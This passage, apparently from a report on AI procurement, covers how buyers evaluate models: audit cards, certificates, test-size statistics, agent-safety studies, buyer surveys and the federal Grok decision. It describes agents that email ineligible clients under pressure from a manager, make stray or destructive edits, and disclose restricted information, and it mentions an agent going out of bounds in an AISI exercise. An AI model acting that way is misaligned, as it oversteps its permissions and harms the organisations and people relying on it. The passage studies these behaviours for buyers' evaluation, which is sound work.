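Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, proposed a standard way to report how an evaluation was done. An *audit card* can be a separate document or a part of a system card. It covers six things:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background;
- what they evaluated, and when the result will go out of date;
- how they did it;
- what access, time and computing power they had;
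- how the developer chose them and who paid;
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can seek corrections.

Throughout, the auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced models from 2023 to early 2025. Each report got 0 for no information on a topic, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. The average was 0.86. Reports did best on limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluators had tested (1.25). They did worst on access (0.35) and on selection and payment (0.15), on which 17 of the 20 gave no information. Outside evaluators did little better than developers on selection and payment, and every METR, Apollo and AISI report in the sample scored 0.

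The scores measure only how fully a report describes the work, but a buyer needs the missing details to decide how far to trust a result. Reporting has improved since then, at least at METR. In its summary of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, METR discloses that the agreement was unpaid, how long the access lasted, and that Anthropic could review and edit the text. Transluce plans to report its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from an association of AI evaluators.

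### How much a certificate is worth

A certificate costs the buyer little. A small organization can't send its own auditor to a cloud host, and a host with a thousand customers couldn't admit an auditor from each. One shared audit gives them all some evidence about passwords, backups and access to data. Weaknesses in these areas are a risk whichever model the organization chooses, and poor security at one supplier can expose the data of several deployments. Preparing for the audit also produces records of responsibilities, incidents and changes, which a seller needs to answer the buyer's questions about D's hidden model.

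Evidence from workplace safety suggests that management standards can improve results as well as paperwork. *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) found that American workplaces certified under the safety standard OHSAS 18001 already had fewer injuries than others before certification, and that their injuries fell by about a further 20% after certification. Nobody has shown the same for ISO/IEC 42001. Injuries are also easier to count than bad answers from a model, so managers may find injuries easier to learn from.

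The usual objection to third-party audits is that the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. When plants chose and paid their auditors, the auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants then cut their pollution. ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and FedRAMP all let the company choose its assessor, although accreditation and professional rules place some constraints on assessors.

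A buyer can reasonably require a security certificate from any seller that will hold sensitive data. The certificate shouldn't replace a test of the model, and the buyer should check that it covers the product and features it is buying. For D, a certificate for the software company's payroll service wouldn't cover the model that summarizes personnel files. The buyer should also record the certificate's dates and exclusions in the register beside the model's version. The buyer can't learn from the certificate whether two products share a model, because an auditor of one has no reason to look at the other.

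## Testing candidate models and choosing among them

A buyer can draw up a shortlist from system cards and certificates, but it has to test the candidates itself. The choice then takes five steps:

1. Name the harms that matter for this deployment.
2. Set a minimum standard for each harm.
3. Test every candidate in the configuration the organization will actually use.
4. Drop any candidate that falls below a minimum.
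5. Compare the price and performance of the rest.

### Minimum standards and weighted scores

A minimum standard is usually a limit on the failure rate, which the buyer can calculate from the number of failures its staff can handle. Suppose the example organization is choosing a model for deployment B, the coding agent that does 5,000 tasks a month. If its engineers can find and undo about 50 stray edits (changes to files outside the task) a month, the agent may make them in at most 1% of tasks. A 1% limit would be too lax for deployment C, where it would allow 5,000 wrongly tagged messages a month. Deleting live data is much worse than a stray edit, so it needs its own limit.

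The usual alternative is a weighted score. In this table, three hypothetical candidates for B have each done 2,000 test tasks. Each candidate starts with 100 safety points and loses ten for every 1% of its tasks that contain a stray edit.

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of work (40% of the score) | 85 | 88 | 80 |
| Cost and speed (30%) | 95 | 50 | 60 |
| Tasks with a stray edit | 80 (4%) | 10 (0.5%) | 12 (0.6%) |
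| Safety points (30%) | 60 | 95 | 94 |
| Weighted score | **80.5** | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Within the 1% limit? | No | Yes | Yes |

X wins because it is cheap and fast, but it would make about 200 stray edits a month, four times as many as the engineers can handle. Under these weights, X's lower cost and higher speed make up for 175 more stray edits a month than Y would make, although nobody at the organization decided that they should. A buyer that uses minimums drops X first, and can then reasonably use a weighted score to choose between Y and Z on quality and price.

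One objection to minimums is that a model that fails in 0.9% of tasks can stay in while one that fails in 1.1% is excluded, even if the second is much cheaper. If a buyer can estimate what a failure costs, it may do better to add the expected cost of failures to the model's bill. If each stray edit takes $100 of an engineer's time to fix, X's 200 edits add $20,000 a month. Minimums work better for harms that money can't easily repair, and for harms to people outside the organization, who get none of the savings. If no candidate meets the minimums, the buyer should narrow the job, for example by removing write access, and test again.

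### Testing the real configuration

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models from early 2026 on the same questions, asked directly and through three kinds of harness. The questions tested truthfulness, social bias, flattery of the user's opinions, and whether the model refused the right requests. Across 60,112 scored answers, two of the harnesses lowered the average share of safe answers by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits a question into parts and handles them in separate model calls, lowered it by 7.3 points.

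The splitting harness also changed the models' ranking. Among the five that took all four tests, Llama 4 came last when asked directly, with 67.0% safe answers. With the harness it came second with 67.9%, because the other four models' scores fell. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed first but dropped from 85.2% to 69.7%.

Some of the drop may come from the test format, because the harness removed the multiple-choice options from most of the separate calls. In a related experiment, Gringras found that switching questions from multiple choice to free text, with a different scoring method, moved safety scores by about 5 to 20 points. A buyer should therefore test models on tasks in the same form as its real ones, ideally taken from its own records. Public test sets are a poor substitute. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089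 real chatbot requests. The test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. The comparison didn't cover real attacks, which the test prompts may still resemble.

The buyer also has to check that each test gives the model a chance to fail. In *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), about 35–49% of agent tasks broke down before the agent could do any harm, often because it couldn't log in or navigate a website. The buyer should leave such runs out of the count because they are not evidence of safety. *OpenAgentSafety* also reports that a model acting as judge sometimes passed a run in which a simple automatic check had detected a leaked document. For B, the buyer should compare the files and database before and after each task, as well as reading the agent's report.

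### How many tests are enough

Suppose a model fails each test independently with probability p. The chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the buyer can rule out any p for which that chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound of

> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 tests without a failure, the upper bound is about 1%. For B, that result is still consistent with up to 50 failures a month.

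| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures | Time B takes to do as many real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 18 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 6 months |
| 1 in 50,000 | About 150,000 | 2½ years |

A buyer that insists on zero failures will reject many good models. If Y's true rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 tests without a stray edit. A larger test can allow some failures. With about 1,950 tests and up to 12 failures, the buyer can still be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and Y would pass about 80% of the time. *CORE-RL* (2026), on systems that learn by trial and error, makes the related point that the number of tests needed grows rapidly as a system's failure rate approaches the limit. It therefore makes sense to start with about a hundred tests per candidate, which will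 expose the very bad ones, and spend the rest of the budget on those near the limit.

Comparing two similar models takes even more tests. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% *power*), with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number needed for each model is roughly

> n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 tests per model, and telling 0.5% from 1% takes about 4,670, a figure Kaur also gives. But telling 1% from 10% takes fewer than 100, and some published gaps between models are even larger. A small buyer can therefore detect large differences with few tests, and should not pay much more for a model because it did slightly better in a small test.

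These numbers assume that the tests are independent, but ten rewordings of one task are not independent tests. Kaur corrects for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each task and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the 2,000 tests of Y were 200 tasks in ten versions each, with a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 1,050 independent tests.

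Running the same prompt more than once is also useful because a model may respond safely one time and unsafely the next. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single run of Llama 3.1 8B disagreed with the majority of 20 runs on about 7.5% of prompts, and the paper recommends at least three runs per prompt. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that failure estimates settled after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt. A buyer with a fixed budget should run many different tasks and repeat only those where a failure would do the most damage.

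### Rare, severe harms

B does 60,000 tasks a year. If it deleted live data once in 50,000 tasks, the organization would lose data about once a year, so 1 in 50,000 isn't a strict limit. Yet it takes about 150,000 trials with no deletions to show that one candidate meets it. At a dollar a trial, testing three candidates would cost $450,000.

A buyer learns very little about such a harm from a smaller test. Kaur calculates that a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of a perfect result on AdvBench, a common set of 520 harmful prompts. Kaur argues that for much rarer failures, developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

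One alternative is to try to provoke the failure. In Kaur's illustration, a team of attackers would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the team fails once, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean results from ordinary prompts, when the unsafe model fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts and the safe one on 1 in 2,000. The team's low success rate against safe models matters as much as its high rate against unsafe ones, because a team that breaks every model can't tell them apart. A buyer that hires such a team should first ask it to attack a model with a known weakness.

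*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) proposes another method, for models that have been *fine-tuned*, or trained further for a particular job. The method reverses the effect of fine-tuning on the model's output probabilities until the failure becomes common, measures the failure rate there, and uses it to estimate the normal rate. The buyer would need the model's raw output scores, which it can get for C but usually not for a model on a developer's servers. The result covers only one specified failure on a given prompt.

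If testers can reproduce a severe failure, the model is capable of it, and the buyer should drop the model or withdraw the permission that made the failure possible. But a clean test doesn't show that the model is incapable of such a failure, so the buyer should rely mainly on permissions to prevent this kind of harm. For example, an agent without permission to delete live tables can't delete them even if it tries.

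### Whether deployment practice matters more than the model

*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) argues that a small firm's choice of model matters much less than how it sets up the agent. The experiment simulated a Hong Kong asset management firm with 38 staff and 415 contacts. An agent had to email quarterly results to existing clients who were professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. Only 14 people met all three conditions. Each time the agent reported that it had finished, a simulated manager complained that it had reached too few people. The manager complained up to six times but never told the agent to break a rule.

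In one version, the agent's instructions stated the task and the three conditions. In another, they described the agent only as helping with client communications and reporting. A third version kept the vague instructions but added four controls: a statement of purpose in every turn, limits on the contact search, a log, and a check before each email.

| Setup | Runs with emails to ineligible people | People emailed per run |
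|---|---|---|
| Conditions stated | 4 of 15 | 14 or 31 |
| Vague instructions | 13 of 15 | 0 to 220 |
| Vague instructions and four controls | 0 of 15 | 14 in 13 of the runs |

The abstract gives 2 of 15 for the first setup, but that figure comes from runs with three complaints instead of six. If the instructions made no difference, a gap as large as 4 to 13 would arise only about once in 400 such experiments. When Voroshilov removed all the controls except the log and the check before each email, the agent still emailed nobody it shouldn't have, although in two runs it sent no emails.

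The study is good evidence that clear instructions and simple controls matter, but poor evidence that they matter more than the model, because Voroshilov hardly varied the model. Every 15-run condition used DeepSeek's deepseek-chat. Voroshilov ran OpenAI's GPT-4o only twice, both times with vague instructions, and both runs hit a limit of 40 steps before the agent had finished. The firm, the data and the manager's messages were invented. Voroshilov, who has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance, designed the controls and scored the results alone. He presents the result as proof that the failure can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does.

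Other researchers have tested different models under the same conditions and found large differences. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) ran ten models through identical simulated office workflows. In one workflow, the share of contract reviews sent to the wrong reviewer ranged from 17% to 92% across models. In another, one model disclosed restricted information in one of nine runs, and several others did so in all nine. On the agent tasks in *OpenAgentSafety*, the rate of unsafe behaviour ranged from 49% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 73% for OpenAI's o3-mini.

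In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) gave models 20 business dilemmas, such as whether to halt food production when contamination is rising but still legal. Without pressure, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 both favoured the cautious option every time. Park then added pressure from shareholders, a crisis or competitors. GPT-5-mini reversed its usual advice in 15 of 60 cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in one. Park sees such rigidity as a problem because a company can't always change the developer's priorities with a better prompt. But a buyer worried about managers pressing an agent to cut corners might prefer a model that rarely changes its advice.

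In Gringras's data, the choice of model explained 1.5% of the variation in safety scores and the harness 0.5%, while the type of test explained 15.1%. This counts against a general rule that setup matters more than the model, although the harnesses all came with clear questions, so the comparison doesn't cover vague instructions. By contrast, when Ma and colleagues added missing checks to their five workflows and reran them with one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the targeted failures occurred in only 3 of 100 new runs.

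The buyer doesn't have to settle which matters more. Writing down the agent's task and limits takes little effort, so the buyer should do that before testing any candidate. It should then run some of the tests with the vaguer instructions that a busy manager might write.

### How much a developer's name reveals

A buyer that can't afford to test every model might rely on the developer's reputation. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) tested 18 models from six developers by having them fill in blanks in short passages. Fourteen of its measures had a clearly worse end, such as more flattery or more false balance between strong and weak evidence. The paper ranked five developers on each of these and found fairly consistent rankings (Kendall's W was 0.527, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings). Anthropic came first or second on 13 of the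 14 measures, and Meta came last on ten.

On most measures, models from the same developer differed from each other about as much as the developers' averages did. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, accounts for much of Meta's poor position. Without it, Meta moves from fifth to third on false balance, where its Llama 3.3 70B did better than every Anthropic model tested. Newer generations also did better than older ones from the same developer in 26 of 30 comparisons, so an old model from a trusted developer may be a worse choice than a rival's new one.

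The agreement across measures is probably weaker evidence than it looks, because five of the 14 measures concern flattery or deference and two are versions of the same false-balance test. The developers' line-ups also weren't comparable, since Google's were mostly its smaller, faster models. None of the measures covers reckless actions or prompt injection. The ranking also doesn't carry over to guessing, where Google's Gemini 4 models did much better than Claude Opus 5.5 in autumn 2026. Bosnjakovic calls the developer's name "a prior rather than a substitute for measurement," which seems right. The name can help a buyer decide which models to test first, but not which to skip.

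### Whether one ranking holds for every risk

A buyer can't test models for one harm and assume that the safest model on that test will also be safest on others. Ma and colleagues compared models on five risks, and none was safest on all five. The risks were misrouted reviews, disclosures of restricted information, agents that jointly overspent a shared limit, reviewers that accepted a powerful manager's false explanation, and emails that misstated whether a discount had approval. Grok 4.3 had the lowest rate of false statements about discounts, at one in 15 runs, but disclosed restricted information in all nine runs of the disclosure test.

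Across the ten pairs of risks, the correlation between model rankings averaged 0.36 and ranged from 0.11 to 0.62, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A model that did well on one risk therefore tended to do somewhat better on the others, but there were many exceptions.

The samples were small, with only 6 to 24 runs per model for each risk, so chance alone would change the rankings somewhat. The researchers therefore simulated the correlations they would see if the true order of the models were the same for both risks in a pair. All ten real correlations were below the typical simulated value, and six were below 97.5% of the simulated values. The simulation treated the measured rates as the true ones, which probably exaggerates the real differences between models and therefore the expected correlation. The exact figure of 0.36 deserves little weight, but the finding that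 the order changes from risk to risk is more reliable.

Gringras also estimated how well a model's average safety score would hold up with different tests and harnesses. The estimated reliability was 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The calculation included only five models, too few to tell whether an overall safety score is useless or very good. A buyer shouldn't base a decision on a score that uncertain, and needs a separate result for each harm it has named.

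## What surveys and interviews show about buyers' use of safety information

Buyers often tell surveyors that safety matters when they choose a model. There is much less evidence that they compare how safely models behave, or that a bad safety result reduces a developer's sales. The safety concerns recorded in the surveys are mostly about data. Two studies of how people handle documentation are more informative, and both found that the documents often lack what a buyer needs. Purchase figures can't separate the effect of safety from the effects of performance, price and habit.

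### What buyers tell surveyors

Menlo Ventures' *2024* (2024), a survey of 600 American IT decision-makers, reports the figure most favourable to safety. When organizations moved to a new language model, 46% cited security and safety as a reason, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% expanded capabilities. If all 600 answered the question, each percentage has a margin of error of about four points, so security and safety may have ranked first by chance.

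Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety-minded developer, so the result suited the firm. But its later reports credit Anthropic's growth to coding, which suggests that the firm wasn't trying to push a story about safety. The survey's wording is a bigger problem, because an executive worried about leaked customer records and one worried about false statements would both have ticked "security and safety".

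Other surveys don't show whether the 46% has since risen or fallen, because they cover different questions and different groups of people. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, had already published *16 Changes to the Way Enterprises Are Building and Buying Generative AI* (Wang and Xu, 2024), and it repeated the research in 2025 and 2026. Between its annual reports, Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed people who build AI applications.

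| Survey | Respondents | What drove the choice of model |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Xu, March 2024 | 70 business leaders, plus interviews | Reasoning ability, reliability and ease of access |
| Menlo Ventures, autumn 2024 | 600 US IT decision-makers | Security and safety, price, and performance, almost equally |
| Wang and colleagues, May 2025 | 100 chief information officers | Security and cost had gained ground on accuracy and reliability |
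| Menlo Ventures, summer 2025 | 150 technical decision-makers | Performance |
| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | 100 senior executives | Rapid gains in capability, in the case of Anthropic's models for software and data analysis |

One executive explained the 2025 result by saying that "for most tasks, all the models perform well enough now". On that view, buyers look at security and price because they have stopped worrying about how the model behaves, so the result may be less encouraging for safety than it sounds.

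### Security usually means data protection

Wang and Xu found that companies wanted "control" over their models, by which they meant keeping their data secure and understanding why a model gave a certain answer. Many bought models through a cloud host because they trusted the host with their data more than they trusted the developer. Some ran open-weight models themselves for the same reason.

By January 2026 this had largely reversed. About 80% of the executives Wang and colleagues surveyed were comfortable using a developer's own service, up from about 40% in March 2024, and some now gave data security as a reason to prefer closed models. Their trust in developers had clearly grown, but they mostly trusted developers to protect their data. A developer that protects data well can still sell a model that guesses on half the questions it can't answer.

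Other sources from 2026 fit this reading. *The Best Enterprise AI System Is One CFOs Are Allowed to Use* (PYMNTS, 2026) argues that a developer's data retention terms can matter more than benchmark scores. In *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026), more than 300 security professionals described how they secure AI. They most often used the general-purpose security tools and processes they already had, and least often used products made specifically for AI.

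Buyers also worry about how models behave. In 2024, Wang and Xu found that fears about false statements and safety were holding back public-facing uses. Companies preferred internal jobs, or jobs where an employee checked the output before a customer saw it. In Menlo Ventures' survey that autumn, 15% of failed pilots involved technical problems, especially false statements, compared with 21% for data privacy and 26% for the cost of implementation. These buyers seem to have considered safety when deciding what to use a model for, but not when choosing which model to use.

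The consultancy EY (2026) found that senior American leaders accept slower rollouts and higher overheads to protect proprietary data, govern autonomous systems and depend less on any one vendor. Governing autonomous systems is more closely related to model safety than protecting data is, but a company can do it by adding approvals and logs, without comparing models.

An article in VentureBeat makes the opposite case, that Anthropic's "safety obsession" is what sells its models to companies. It argues that large companies want predictable behaviour, products ready for compliance checks, and stable operation. That is plausible, and it would mean that buyers reward safety without looking at safety scores. However, the article quotes a partner at Menlo Ventures, so it isn't fully independent of the investors' own reports. The managers in a March survey published by Fortune (2026) instead most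 wanted a tool that would connect to their existing systems, and they weren't asking for smarter models.

Wang and colleagues found that companies increasingly use outside benchmarks such as LM Arena as a first filter, then run their own trials. LM Arena ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, so a confident wrong answer can beat "I don't know". Even careful buyers may therefore screen out a safe but less popular model before they consider safety.

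### How local governments use AI FactSheets

The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, mostly state and local, asks vendors of AI products to complete an *AI FactSheet* with 23 open-ended questions about the product, including its purpose, training data, performance and oversight. Vendors generally have to complete one before they can join the coalition or sell to its members. The coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry.

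Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied how well this works. They interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies, for 60 to 90 minutes each, and analysed 39 completed FactSheets. They also presented early results to vendors and officials at a one-hour workshop and used the reactions to develop their recommendations. The researchers had volunteered in the coalition and worked with its leaders, which might have softened their criticism, but their findings are quite critical.

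Eight of the nine vendor interviewees came from firms with 50 employees or fewer, and their jobs ranged from chief executive to marketing lead. The form's readers included IT managers, privacy officers, a procurement specialist and a finance specialist from a small city. The finance specialist had no interest in the technology and wanted to know "how does it solve the problem?" The same form also has to serve a privacy officer, who may need to know exactly what data the system learned from.

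Two researchers used a published rubric to score each FactSheet from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive information). Vendors did best at explaining their product's purpose and limits, with 16 of 39 getting the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score. One vendor wrote only that it had collected a dataset "with proprietary methods".

Of the 39 FactSheets, 21 contained no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance without giving a number. Vendors that gave numbers often didn't say what they had tested the product on, as in "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", and none of them had used a public dataset. Some answered the question about performance with business benefits, such as a 70 to 90% cut in report-writing time. A city comparing two chatbots could use such answers to learn what each is for, but not which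 one makes more things up.

Kuehnert and colleagues attribute the gaps to the form's three conflicting purposes. Vendors use it to advertise, since a public registry may be where a customer first sees their product. Officials want to use it to judge quality and risk. Both also use it to start a relationship, in which the conversation that follows matters more than the written answers. A vendor trying to make a good first impression has little reason to volunteer its failure rates.

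Vendors gave other reasons for withholding information. Anything they send to a public body may become public under freedom-of-information laws, and one complained that their answers "could get right into your competitor's hands". Another called the firm's methods "our edge". Many vendors also build on another developer's model and don't know how it was trained. Some suggested replacing part of the form with a list of common models to tick. That would help a buyer who keeps a register, because a vendor such as the seller of deployment D, the personnel software, could identify its model as GPT even if it couldn't describe the model's training.

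Officials who couldn't judge quality from the FactSheet often relied on SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates instead, but found no comparable certificate for bias or model behavior. The coalition's review mainly checks whether a FactSheet is complete. It leaves each government to check the FactSheet's accuracy, and many lack the staff to do so.

The FactSheet works much better as the start of a conversation with the vendor. One official described a vendor that gave imperfect but honest answers because it trusted that the agency wasn't trying to catch it out. Another vendor wrote that it controls bias through "a mandatory human review process", and a buyer could ask who the reviewers are and how often they overrule the system. Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to base a quality certificate on FactSheets alone, and governments to add audits, pilots or their own tests.

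The findings don't fully apply to the leading developers, whose system cards contain far more test results than these FactSheets do. The researchers also didn't track purchases from FactSheet to contract, so they can't tell how often a vendor lost a sale because of a poor answer.

### How developers choose models on Hugging Face

The person choosing an open-weight model, such as the one in deployment C, may well be a programmer. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 "producers", who publish language models on Hugging Face, and 95 "consumers", who use such models in software on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They recruited participants by email in April and May 2026, partly at random and partly by targeting people active in the previous six months.

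Respondents rated how important each of ten kinds of information was in choosing a model. This table shows six of them, with the share of respondents who rated each as critical.

| Information | Consumers | Producers |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 40% | 51% |
| Documentation | 38% | 48% |
| Licence | 35% | 49% |
| Benchmark or leaderboard results | 26% | 22% |
| Which model it was built on | 25% | 49% |
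| A known organization behind it | 13% | 10% |

None of the ten options was a safety test, so the survey can't show that consumers ignore such tests. Consumers might also count safety results as part of the documentation or the benchmarks. The researchers came closest to asking about safety in a question on the main risks of reusing a model, where each person could pick three. Among consumers, 42% chose performance that doesn't match the developer's claims, 32% incomplete or unclear documentation, 20% hidden bias and 19% security flaws in the model's files. Programmers who are still unsure whether a model will work at all may not yet have considered whether it will follow instructions in a malicious email.

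Their complaint about documentation seems fair. Only 22% of producers fully documented more than 80% of their models. Nearly two-thirds said that time pressure often or always hindered documentation, while only about 13% said the same of competition. People who give models away mostly lack time to document them, whereas companies that sell products, such as the FactSheet vendors, also fear helping their rivals. A ready-made template would help the first group much more.

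Ajibode and colleagues also found that producers and consumers disagree about where information belongs. For evaluation results, 65% of producers named the README file, while consumers most often named the model card (38%). The groups' answers differed significantly for 16 of 20 kinds of information. However, Hugging Face displays a model's README file as its model card, so part of the disagreement may be about names.

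When information was missing, consumers looked for it in the model's code repository, research papers and online discussions, or asked other users. Many also ran small tests. If they were still unsure, some switched to a better-documented model, and one consumer would use the doubtful model only for experiments. These habits are sensible, but small tests will miss most rare failures.

Only about 31% of consumers had traced a model back beyond its immediate parent. To check the base model, 40% relied on tags and cards on the platform, 24% on the organization's reputation, and 15% on a manual audit or inspection of the model's parameters, while 12% did no check. A buyer therefore can't count on the programmers who installed its models to know whether two of them share an ancestor.

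Consumers favoured compulsory model-card templates and a duty to disclose which models and data a model depends on. None picked compulsory use of SPDX, a format for listing components, as a useful step, and about a third expected people to resist it. They wanted much of the information that SPDX lists are meant to contain but doubted that the lists would be accurate or worth the work.

Only about 7% of invited producers and 5% of invited consumers took part, and people with strong feelings about documentation may have been more likely to reply. Respondents also described their own habits, and may have made them sound better than they are. The results are a useful guide to how some active programmers choose open models, but provide little evidence about how a company's purchasing department chooses a chatbot.

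### What companies actually buy

Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) estimated in Menlo Ventures' report *2025* that Anthropic's share of large companies' spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 24% in 2024 and 40% in 2025. They attribute the rise to coding, where they put Anthropic's share at 54% and OpenAI's at 21%. The figures don't distinguish companies that bought Claude because it was safe from those that bought it because it wrote good code, so they don't prove that safety attracts buyers.

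Few large companies were using DeepSeek's models in 2025. Wang and colleagues found DeepSeek in production at 3% of the companies they surveyed, compared with 23% for OpenAI's o3, and Menlo Ventures put its share of business usage at 1%. Both surveys came before CAISI published its safety test results in September, so the low figures can't be a reaction to DeepSeek's poor performance in those tests. Menlo attributes the low use to weaker performance, the difficulty of running open-weight models, and reluctance to use services from Chinese companies. That reluctance may include some concern about safety, as well as about data and politics.

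Most customers change developers too rarely for a safety report to affect market shares quickly. In Menlo Ventures' 2025 survey, 66% of builders had upgraded to another model from the same developer over the previous year, 23% hadn't changed models and only 11% had changed vendors. Upgrades could be fast, with 45% of Anthropic's users adopting the new Sonnet model within a month of Claude 4's release. Replacing the model in a working system often takes longer. In Marshall's account of the October 2026 survey, 36% of those who had done so needed more than a month of extra engineering, and only 13% found it almost effortless.

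Companies also keep using old models because they have no pressing reason to remove them. Wang and colleagues found that many companies still ran earlier OpenAI models because they "work well enough". If a newer model goes beyond its instructions less often, that gives these companies a reason to upgrade only if somebody notices the difference.

Some purchases happen before anyone has had a chance to read a safety document. Tully and colleagues estimate that 27% of spending on AI applications starts with individual users instead of a central purchasing decision, and that the share may be close to 40% once employees' personal subscriptions are included. By the time the purchasing department sees a contract, hundreds of staff may already depend on the product. Rejecting it for a poor safety profile is then much harder than leaving it off a shortlist would have been.

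A company's total spending on AI doesn't show how much it trusts AI. *Companies Are Investing in AI, Despite Trusting It Less* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study that found companies were still spending heavily on AI although they distrusted it in some areas. A company may accept a model it doesn't fully trust because it expects its staff to catch the mistakes, or because its competitors have AI models.

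The closest thing to a visible reaction is a drop in companies' willingness to let agents change live systems. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes two VentureBeat surveys of organizations that use autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% let agents make certain changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year. In August, 56% did or planned to. If 100 people answered in each month, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 250 pairs of surveys.

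Two percentages aren't enough to establish what caused the fall from 75% to 56%. News about agents that went out of bounds, such as Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's exercise, may have contributed, but Plumb suggests a different explanation, that companies lack good ways to judge whether an agent is reliable. VentureBeat's results also vary a lot from month to month. The share of companies that named the price per million tokens as a factor in choosing AI infrastructure rose from 11% in August to 23% in September. Either buyers' priorities change very quickly or different sorts of people answer each month. If the fall is real, it again shows buyers restricting the model's job, not necessarily replacing the model.

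### Studies that would isolate the effect of safety

None of these surveys or market figures isolates the effect of safety information on what buyers choose, but an experiment could. Researchers would recruit people who buy AI for their organizations and show them pairs of models with different prices, quality scores and failure rates. They would vary each feature at random, so the safer model would sometimes be cheaper and sometimes more expensive. If cutting the guessing rate by ten percentage points attracted as many buyers as a 15% discount, that reduction would be worth about 15% of the price to them.

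The researchers could also give only half of the buyers the failure rates. Suppose that 50% of the buyers without the rates chose the safer model, and 60% of the buyers with the rates did. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 385 buyers in each group. A survey of 100 executives, split in two, could reliably detect only differences of about 26 points or more. The researchers should also vary the format, because buyers who ignore a rate on page 200 of a system card might act on the same rate in a short table.

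Survey respondents don't spend money on the models they choose, so the next step would be a trial with real purchases. A cloud host that sells several developers' models could show safety results beside the price to a random half of its customers, then compare what the two halves bought. It should assign all of a company's staff to the same half, because colleagues who saw different pages would talk to each other. The host would need to run the trial for several months, because many companies take weeks to replace a model.

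Researchers can't randomly assign safety incidents, but with spending records they could compare the affected model with a similar one that had no incident. If monthly spending on the affected model fell from $100,000 to $94,000 while spending on the other rose from $100,000 to $103,000, the estimated effect would be a monthly loss of $9,000. This estimate is valid only if spending on both models would have changed by the same amount without the incident. New models come out every few weeks, so that often won't be true. Averaging over many incidents and excluding those that coincided with a launch or a price cut would help.

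In any of these studies, researchers should record what a company lets a model do as well as how much it spends on the model. A company that learns that an agent acts recklessly and removes its write access has used the safety information well, even though its spending may not change.

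## Two federal decisions: Grok and Claude

Surveys rarely show whether an official's safety warning reached the person who signed the contract. Leaks and court filings give more detail on two US government decisions. Officials warned that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, complied too readily with unsafe requests, but the Pentagon still agreed to use it on classified systems. The Pentagon then excluded Anthropic's Claude because of the limits Anthropic put on its use, although the government later conceded in court that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other model of its kind.

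### GSA's approval of Grok

In July 2025, Grok gave antisemitic and pro-Hitler answers to users of X, Musk's social network. The likely cause was an instruction in Grok's *system prompt* (text a model reads before each conversation) to "not shy away" from certain claims. xAI later removed the instruction. FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* reports that GSA had by then been close to offering Grok to federal agencies, and that the plan fell through.

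GSA's AI safety team then examined Grok 3 and Grok 4 with help from the agency's data scientists. They tried to reproduce the reported problems, looked for the root cause and tested for systematic bias. The chief data officer's office reviewed the results and decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the safety team's guidelines. In September, GSA announced that agencies could buy Grok 4 for 42 cents until March 2027.

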